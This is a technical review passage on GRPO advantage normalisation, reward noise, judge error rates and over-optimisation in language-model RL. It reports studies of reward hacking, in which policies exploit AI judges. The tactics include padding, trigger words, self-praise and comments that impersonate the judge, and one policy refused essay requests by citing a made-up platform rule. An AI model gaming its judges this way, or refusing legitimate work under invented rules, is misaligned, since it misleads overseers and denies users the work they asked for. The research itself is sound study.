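Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, tracked the size of the gradient while training a small Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO. The gradient's size determines how far each update moves the policy. The rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether the answer was correct. The gradient often shrank almost to zero when most responses in a batch earned the same reward, and at other times it spiked. They trace the spikes to responses that have just crossed from wrong to right, which is consistent with GRPO giving a large advantage to the only correct response in a group.

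Their remedy is to add a small random number to every reward before computing advantages:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The main experiments added noise with a $\sigma$ of about 0.03 to the rewards, so a pass might earn 1.02 and a failure −0.04. After the same amount of training, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 90.8% with noise and 89.1% without it. On the harder MATH problems, it was 52.6% with noise and 48.0% without. The noisy runs passed the ordinary runs' final accuracy after about a ninth of the training steps. Random rewards alone can improve Qwen models, so the experiments also included Llama and Mistral models, and the noise sped up their learning too.

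When every response in a group ties, the noise alone determines the advantages. Suppose four responses all pass and the random numbers added to their rewards are +0.03, −0.01, 0 and −0.02. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.60, −0.53, 0 and −1.07. These are as large as the advantages in a group with real successes and failures, but they have nothing to do with quality. Over many groups they average out, so the noise keeps changing the policy without moving it in a consistent direction. Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise encourages exploration by giving varied rewards to partly correct answers, though it varies the rewards of answers with no merit just as much.

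The amount of noise should hardly matter in a tied group, because the division rescales it. But noise at a fifth of the best size helped only a little, so ties probably don't fully explain why noise helps. Noise at ten times the best size could obscure the real reward and make the policy worse. When the researchers replaced the rules with a reward model that gives continuous scores, adding noise made no visible difference.

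An AI judge that samples its verdicts already adds some noise. Unlike the noise in *ReDit*, though, the judge's errors may depend on what the response contains.

### Small gaps and full-sized advantages

In a group of four with one pass, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If a judge rates four responses 8, 7, 7 and 7, the mean is 7.25, but the standard deviation and the advantages are the same. One extra point from the judge therefore counts for as much as the difference between a pass and a failure. Ratings of 7.01, 7, 7 and 7 would also give the same advantages.

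Suppose eight responses all deserve a 7, and the judge has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving each one an 8. The grades will differ in 57% of such groups, and each of those groups produces a full-sized update even though the responses are equally good. A pass/fail judge with a pass mark of 6 would pass a response whether it rated it 7 or 8, so these errors would have no effect. But it would be just as vulnerable to errors on responses close to the pass mark.

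Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, preserves the size of the gap. The table shows both versions with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards | Divided by the standard deviation | Mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.075, −0.025, −0.025, −0.025 |

The protection works only if both rewards have the same range. Without rescaling, ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 7 give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, the same as one pass and three failures.

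Without the division, the developer's choice of reward scale also affects training. Shrinking every reward by the same factor changes little except the balance with the KL penalty, because Adam, the usual optimiser, adapts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. A larger effect is that prompts with wide reward gaps between responses now count for more than prompts with narrow ones. This is desirable if narrow gaps are mostly judge error, but it also gives less weight to small improvements that are real.

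Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame the magnified gaps for reward hacking in image generation and call them an "illusory advantage". They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with models that score one picture at a time. Pictures for the same prompt tended to get nearly identical scores, and the gradient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of those scores, so small gaps were magnified. The scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark with one scoring model and oversaturated with another.

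As a remedy, Wang and colleagues compared the eight pictures for each prompt in pairs and used each picture's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

Each reward is a win rate over seven binary comparisons, so it can take eight values. Training on win rates raised the generator's score from 61.3 to 69.5 on the researchers' own benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts. Training on single-picture scores raised it to 63.6 with one scoring model and lowered it to 58.8 with the other. The generator trained on win rates also did best on three measures of picture quality that were not used in training.

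Win rates do not remove the magnification, because the method still divides by the standard deviation. If the comparisons produce a consistent ranking of eight pictures, the advantages run in even steps from −1.53 to +1.53, whether the pictures are nearly identical or very different. The ranking does cap an outlier's advantage, which could reach +2.65 with raw scores. The comparisons may also be more reliable than the scores, as the researchers argue. But the pairwise judge was a newer model that reasons before it answers, so their evidence cannot separate these effects from the effect of changing the judge. The results come from pictures and may not carry over to text.

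### Reward variance and the speed of learning

If dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies errors, not dividing has a cost of its own. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward with low variance makes learning slow, however accurate it is. The variance in question is the spread of rewards over the responses that the policy is likely to write. If $V$ is its average over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

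$$V^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. When a reward hardly separates the likely responses, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it also cannot grow quickly. The result holds for both the true quality and the reward used in training.

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several rewards, using a large existing reward model to measure true quality. They made one reward by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a variance of 0.11. Another came from a reward model that ranked 66% of the policy's responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate ones. Across the rewards, the gain in true quality after one pass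 through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

The advantage of a less accurate reward did not always last. One such reward beat training on the true scores for the first couple of passes, but with enough training the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise as much.

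A coarse reward can have high variance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average $m$, their variance is at most $m(1-m)$, and it reaches that limit only when every reward is 0 or 1. With an average of 0.75, pass/fail rewards have a variance of 0.19. A fine-grained judge that gives half the responses 0.7 and the other half 0.8 has the same average but a variance of 0.0025. By the formula, the minimum learning time is about four times as long with the fine-grained judge. This difference shrinks when nearly every response passes. At a pass rate of 99%, pass/fail rewards have a variance of only 0.01, and the minimum time with the fine-grained judge is about 1.6 times as long.

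The same reward can also have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between language models, so a pass mark or rating scale that works well for one policy may work poorly for another.

The theorem concerns raw rewards, and the main experiments used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the advantages large again when the variance is low, which may offset some of the slowdown, but it also enlarges the judge's errors by the same factor.

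*ReDit* cites the theorem to support adding noise, arguing that noise raises the variance of the rewards. But the theorem is about differences between responses. Fresh random noise leaves the expected reward of every response unchanged, so it does not help separate good responses from bad ones.

### Rewarding the best of several failures

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. The sign depends on whether the response scored above or below its group's mean. With graded rewards, a failed response can score above the mean and so get a positive advantage.

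Suppose a confident mistake earns −2, a milder mistake earns −1, and correct responses earn positive rewards. If a group of four responses earns −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the milder mistake has an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. One correct response and three equally scored wrong ones would get the same values, so GRPO reinforces the milder mistake as strongly as it would a lone correct response.

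This can't happen with pass/fail rewards, because no failure can score above the mean. The inversion requires at least two grades of failure, and a scale from 0 to 10 has several. Four bad medical answers graded 2, 2, 2 and 3 produce the same advantages as the example above.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, studied the problem in a setting where correctness was known. Their policy, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, was itself a verifier. It read a question and two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. A fixed rule then turned the two ratings into a reward:

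| Rating of the right answer minus rating of the wrong one | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 |
| −4 or −3 | −2 |

In one example, the policy rated the right answer −1 and the wrong one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this incorrect response an advantage of +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages.

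Their method, correctness-relative policy optimisation (CoRPO), does not let the baseline fall below a minimum reward for correct responses:

$$b = \max\big(R_{\text{min}}, \, \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big), \qquad A_i = r_i - b$$

With $R_{\text{min}}$ set to 0, as in the experiments, the two methods compare as follows:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages, without division | CoRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
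| −2, −2, −2, −1 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 | −2, −2, −2, −1 |
| −2, −2, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 0, +2 | −2, −2, −1, +1 |
| −1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −1.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.75 | −1.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.75 |

When the group does badly on average, CoRPO discourages every failure and reinforces a rare success less than GRPO does. Once the average passes the threshold, it works like GRPO. The higher baseline also guards against sampling error, because a small group gives only a rough estimate of the policy's true average reward. About half the time the estimate is too low, which inflates every advantage in the group.

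In principle, CoRPO could also learn from groups in which every response fails equally badly, since each response would get the same negative advantage. It could not do so in these experiments because Garg and colleagues discarded groups whose rewards were all the same.

The verifiers were trained on coding or maths and tested on both. In the results below, pass@16 is the share of problems the verifier got right in at least one of sixteen attempts, and mean@16 is its average accuracy across all sixteen.

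| Training | Test | GRPO pass@16 | CoRPO pass@16 | GRPO mean@16 | CoRPO mean@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8% | 87.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 88.8% | 90.1% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 89.3% | 88.4% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 83.4% | 83.9% | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. The researchers conclude that it learns more transferable reasoning, but the differences are small. The maths test had 157 problems, so the gain from 88.8% to 90.1% is only two more correct answers.

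Whether GRPO should reinforce the best of several failed answers depends on what the lower grades mean. Ahmadi and colleagues wanted this behaviour because a medical answer that meets 17 of 18 criteria is better than one that meets five, even though both are incomplete. Garg and colleagues limit their argument to tasks with an objective right answer and a reward that measures partial success poorly. On an open-ended task, someone using CoRPO would also have to choose the lowest acceptable grade, which would bring a pass mark back into a graded scale.

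An appendix to *CoRPO* compares whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 with a coarser scale of four ratings from −2 to 2. With the coarser scale, the verifier's mean@16 rose from 37% to 56% on its own subject and from 50% to 53% on the other. Its pass@16 fell from 85% to 83% on its own subject and stayed at 82% on the other. Garg and colleagues think the coarser scale gave a clearer learning signal, with fewer tiny differences in partial credit.

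This comparison is weak evidence about how many grades an AI judge should use. The policy used the scales to write ratings, and no AI judge used either scale to grade the policy's work. Changing the scale altered both the policy's task and the rewards it could receive, and choosing among four ratings may be easier to learn than choosing among eleven. Both runs used CoRPO, so the comparison also doesn't test standard GRPO.

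### Length penalties that reverse the sign

Small gaps between graded rewards also leave the sign of an advantage vulnerable to anything else that enters the reward. Developers often add a length penalty, because reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer. One method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), divides the quality reward by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha L_i / \bar L}$$

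Here $L_i$ is the length of the response, $\bar L$ is the average length in the group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example below $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the better responses are longer.

| Response | Length relative to average | Graded reward | After penalty | Pass/fail reward | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.82 | 0.590 | 1 | 0.719 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.602 | 1 | 0.752 |
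| C | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.614 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.628 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.608 | 0.5 | 0.368 |

With graded rewards, A and B start above the mean and end below it, so the update discourages the two best responses and reinforces the two worst. With pass/fail rewards, all four advantages keep their signs. Signs can still flip when nearly every response passes, because a very long passing response can then fall below the mean.

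Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, counted how often advantages changed sign when they applied GR³ to the original rewards of stored groups of sixteen responses. They then repeated the count after converting the same rewards to 0 or 1 in four ways, such as giving a 1 to the top half of each group, and averaged the results.

| Source of the reward | Reversals with graded rewards | Reversals with binary rewards |
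|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Judge with a rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge with one overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |

Both figures in each row are for the same responses, so the difference between them comes from the form of the reward. The rows are harder to compare with one another because the responses scored by the reward model came from a policy trained with the length penalty, and the others came from policies trained without it.

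For the rubric judge, the researchers added up the verdicts on the separate criteria, then converted the total to 0 or 1. The result therefore concerns how many values the final reward can take, and a reward built from many binary verdicts can be as vulnerable as a fine-grained rating. No one trained a policy on the binary versions, which discard all differences in quality within each half of the scale.

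The researchers tested whether reversals harm training. Unmodified GR³ made responses about a third shorter than training on quality alone did, but it kept only 75.5% of the quality gain. When they set every reversed advantage to zero, the policy kept 86.8% of the gain at nearly the same length. When they restored the original advantages instead, it kept 80.0%.

Weng and colleagues' own method computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to shorter responses that already have positive advantages, so the bonus cannot change an advantage's sign. The bonus is larger when the responses with positive advantages are close in quality. This method kept 102.0% of the gain, again with responses about a third shorter. When they gave the bonus a fixed strength, it still could not change any sign, but the policy kept only 82.0% of the gain.

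## Random error, bias and over-optimisation of judge scores

Suppose a judge gives an 8 to an answer that deserves a 7. If the extra point was random error, the next answer of the same kind is about as likely to lose a point as to gain one, and the errors cancel out over many updates. If the judge added the point because the answer was long, it will do the same for the next long answer, and the policy will learn to write longer answers.

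Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

$$s(x, y) = q(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the judge's bias, which depends on features of the response such as length or tone. Reward hacking then means that the average of $B$ rises while the average of $q$ does not.

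The random error in a judge's scores can be large. Patel and colleagues had a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts sixteen times, on a scale from 1 to 10. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure how well the sixteen rankings agreed. The median W was 0.614, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.59 between any two rankings. They suggest that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

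Noise of this kind makes individual updates more erratic but favours no type of response. Averaging $n$ independent verdicts on the same response divides the variance of the noise by $n$ but leaves the bias unchanged. Using different judges helps only if their biases differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a panel of nine leading models whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

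### Errors in a pass/fail verdict

A pass/fail judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let $a$ be the share of bad responses it passes (false positives) and $b$ the share of good responses it fails (false negatives). If a share $p$ of the policy's responses are good, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the expected reward is $0.1 + 0.7p$. Increasing the true pass rate $p$ from 50% to 60% raises the expected reward by 0.07 instead of 0.10, so 70% of the signal is left. The constant 0.1 has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

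The factor $1 - a - b$ is known as Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that its sign determines whether GRPO improves the policy. If the index is positive, good responses become more common. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. They also worked out the difference between the average advantages of good and bad responses:

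$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{1 - a - b}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A judge's mistakes change $\sigma$ as well as the index, so under standard GRPO the share of the signal that survives depends on how good the policy already is:

| True pass rate | Difference with a perfect judge | Difference with $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$ | Share left |
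|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

A perfect judge gives a strong policy's rare failures very large negative advantages. If the judge also fails good responses at random (false negatives), failing grades become common and the real failures get less extreme advantages. In Rad and colleagues' model, the policy's failure rate late in training shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives, where $t$ is the number of training steps, but only in proportion to $1/t$ with them. Cutting the failure rate to a quarter therefore takes four times as many steps with false negatives, instead of twice as many.

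In the model, a noisy judge with a positive index eventually produces the same policy as a perfect one, but real runs have limited time. A small Qwen model trained to write Python code with an index of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards. A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because noise weakens the reward signal relative to the penalty.

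Policies can nevertheless learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions. A Qwen model trained with these rewards reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the index was 0.4, so the formula leaves out some factors that matter.

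### When length raises the false-positive rate

The derivation assumes that the judge has one error rate for all bad responses and another for all good ones. Suppose instead that the judge is biased towards long responses, and passes 10% of bad short responses but 30% of bad long ones. It fails 20% of good responses at either length.

| Policy's responses | True pass rate | False-positive rate | Expected reward |
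|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 10% | 0.380 |
| Short and slightly better | 45% | 10% | 0.415 |
| Long, no better | 40% | 30% | 0.500 |
| Long and much worse | 20% | 30% | 0.400 |

Writing longer responses earns 0.12, more than three times as much as raising the true pass rate by five points. The policy would even profit from halving its true pass rate if that were the price of writing at length. For small changes, length pays better than quality when

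$$(1 - p)\,\Delta a > (1 - a - b)\,\Delta p$$

where $\Delta a$ is the rise in the false-positive rate from extra length and $\Delta p$ is the rise in the true pass rate that the same amount of training could achieve. The factor $1 - p$ appears because only bad responses benefit from false positives. If 90% of responses were already good, the extra length would earn only 0.02. A policy is therefore most tempted on prompts it cannot yet answer well.

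Exploiting the bias also weakens the incentive to improve content. Once all responses are long, Youden's index is 0.5 instead of 0.7. If longer responses pushed the false-positive rate to 80%, the index would be zero and better content would not increase the expected reward.

A bounded scale limits the reward from any single scoring mistake. If an unbounded reward model adds 0.01 points per word, a thousand extra words earn ten points, and the policy can keep adding more. A judge that rates from 0 to 10 can give at most 10, and a pass/fail judge at most a pass. But the bound does not correct the mistake, and a bad response that reaches the top of the scale earns as much as an excellent one. If all the responses reach the top, they get the same score and the policy stops learning.

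### Errors that a policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small language models on sums with decimals, using a program that checked answers against the correct ones, and added errors to its pass/fail verdicts. With moderate random errors, the models learned more slowly but eventually reached a similar level. The result was similar when the program rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

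False positives did lasting damage when the policy could trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 85.6% of the problems after training on correct verdicts, 64.3% when the program passed any response containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when it passed any response containing "python". In the "Certainly" run, the policy put the word before its usual working, and improvement stalled when nearly everything passed. In the "python" run, it wrote code it could not run and made up the output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

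The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the grading program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Learning levelled off when the program accepted them on both sides of the right answer, but could collapse when it accepted them on only one side. The one-sided program made fewer mistakes. A better predictor was how often the untrained policy used the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward this earned. When the trigger word worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

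### The rise and fall of the reference reward

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as the reference. They used it to choose the better response in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

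As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy reward kept rising, while the reference reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the reference reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first term describes the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how quickly they fade. On this curve, the reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could move further before the reward declined. A KL penalty did not raise the reference reward at any given distance and had the same effect as stopping early.

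Gao and colleagues also explain why noise alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of a response with proxy reward $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Some of the optimisation is wasted on lucky scores, but a higher score always means higher expected quality. The fall in quality under heavy optimisation has instead been attributed to the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model would go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

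The reference model always chose the response it scored higher, so its binary labels contained no random errors. Over-optimisation still occurred, even though the proxy rewards were continuous.

A larger set of comparisons allows more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

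$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once the data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Adding noise to the labels did not change the shape of this relationship. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the responses of a fixed model, though, and did not run reinforcement learning.

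### Judges that reason before scoring

A language model that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool than a reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. They then trained three policies, using each judge's probability-weighted mean score as the reward.

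All the policies trained by non-reasoning judges eventually hacked their judges. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the reference judge fell. A larger judge delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the decline. A KL penalty and a list of grading criteria written by the reference judge did not prevent it either.

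With reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising to the end of training. Agreement with the reference on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted this difference between the judges. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed slightly better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878) than the reasoning judge with four billion (0.859).

The high reference scores were false. An eight-billion-parameter Llama policy, trained with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, had learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it wrote that platform policy forbade writing essays, made up a rule to that effect, marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. The policy did this in all of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against this trick, but the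 judge still gave the responses high scores.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the popular Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5. A reference reward can therefore miss reward hacking if the reference judge has the same weakness as the training judge.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that only picked the better of two responses, using win rates within each group as rewards, as in *Pref-GRPO*. As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge came to score worse with the reference judge, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge learned to fool the reference judge, this time by inventing extra requirements that its own response happened to meet. This second policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, where the policy trained on 0-to-9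 scores had reached 39.1%. The pairwise judge and the 0-to-9 judge also differed in size, so the gap does not show that binary comparisons are easier to exploit.

### Biases added on purpose

In experiments with real judges, researchers have to guess which bias a policy exploited. Wang and colleagues avoided this by adding biases of their own. One judge scored each response with a rubric, and a second checked whether it had a particular feature, such as certain words or explicit self-praise. The reward was

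$$r = s_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on two datasets, one of instructions and one of medical questions, with four biases each.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step when the reward had clearly separated from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also checked whether the feature tended to accompany good responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that the feature did tend to accompany good responses.

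| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | A set format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

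On both datasets, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature was already correlated with good work. This is probably because training on real quality makes such a feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that a short training run can fail to reveal a bias that the policy would exploit in a longer one.

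The damage carried over to other tests. On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3, while the three policies that hacked their judge scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On medical questions, only the policy that learned to praise itself scored lower than before training.

The researchers also varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1. A larger bonus sped up discovery, but the model still took longer to pick up features that rarely accompanied good work. After discovery, the size of the bonus hardly mattered. In the run that rewarded a set format, the share of high-scoring responses using it took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. This may be partly because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. When the clean scores in a group tie, a bonus of 0.3 produces the same advantages as a bonus of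 1. Capping the reward for a biased feature therefore offers less protection than the raw rewards suggest.

### Correctness decisions and debate

Judges have less room for taste when they only decide whether an answer is correct, but policies exploit these judgements too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution eight times and decided each time whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so it could take nine values even though each verdict was binary.

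The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's decisions became less and less related to the truth. The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of responses contained such comments. Averaging eight votes reduced the noise in the reward but did not fix the judge's weaknesses.

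In the debate version, the same model played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to solving problems, which may explain part of the delay in hacking, but probably not the higher peak.

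Under debate, some of the hacking shifted to the critic, which wrote in bold type and capitals that solutions contained fatal errors. In early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed. They suspect that a strongly optimised model will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in the training prevents it.

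Kenton and colleagues tried other verdict formats. Without a critic, asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to assess one at a time. Allowing draws in the debate, which adds a third grade, worked no better than having no critic.

A judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a very small Qwen model on grade-school maths, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the answers. The policy learned to get high scores for wrong answers, and its true accuracy collapsed. They prevented the collapse by penalising large gradients, which steers training away from responses whose score depends on a small detail.

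### The same bias on coarse and fine scales

Policies in these experiments exploited scores from 0 to 9, choices between two responses, and verdicts of right or wrong, so hacking is possible with all three. No experiment changed only the number of grades, so the results don't show whether that number affects how soon hacking starts or how much harm it does.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and padding makes the judge overrate a response by half a point. A judge with a fine scale gives nearly every padded response an extra 0.5, or 5% of the scale. A pass/fail judge with a pass mark of 6 changes its verdict only on responses whose true quality is between 5.5 and 6. These make up 5% of the total, and each goes from fail to pass, so the average score also rises by 5% of the scale. A real improvement of half a point would raise the average score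 by the same amount on either scale, so the pass/fail scale does not favour quality over padding.

The result changes if most responses deserve similar scores. If most deserve about 5.7, padding turns most failures into passes, so the bias raises the reward far more under the pass/fail judge than on the fine scale. If most deserve a 3, adding half a point through padding doesn't change the pass/fail reward. The fine scale rewards every small increase in length, whereas the pass/fail judge rewards padding only when it lifts a response over the pass mark. The policy must first write such a response by chance, and that response then gets the same reward as a good one.

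## Merging fine scores into fewer levels

A developer can merge nearby scores into one level to keep a judge's small preferences from influencing the policy. If every score from 6 to 8 earns the same reward, an extra half point usually doesn't change the reward, whether the judge gave it for padding or for a clearer explanation.

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for merging scores. They found that policies often did better when a few levels replaced a reward model's continuous scores, which almost never tie. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues against merging scores all the way down to pass/fail, because a policy's behaviour can then change without affecting any verdict.

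### Equally good answers with unequal scores

The prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers, since the tournament includes singles and doubles. Viswanathan and colleagues scored a set of answers with Skywork V1, a popular reward model. These are seven of them:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
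| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Djokovic and Farah are both correct, but their scores are 18 points apart, and Farah scores below Sock, who did not win. If a policy's four responses named Djokovic, Hsieh, Cabal and Farah, all of them correct, GRPO would give them advantages of +1.41, +0.41, −0.63 and −1.20, so the policy would learn to answer "Djokovic".

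Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. They measure its quality with two probabilities. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses gets a clearly higher score, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get nearly the same score:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

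$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

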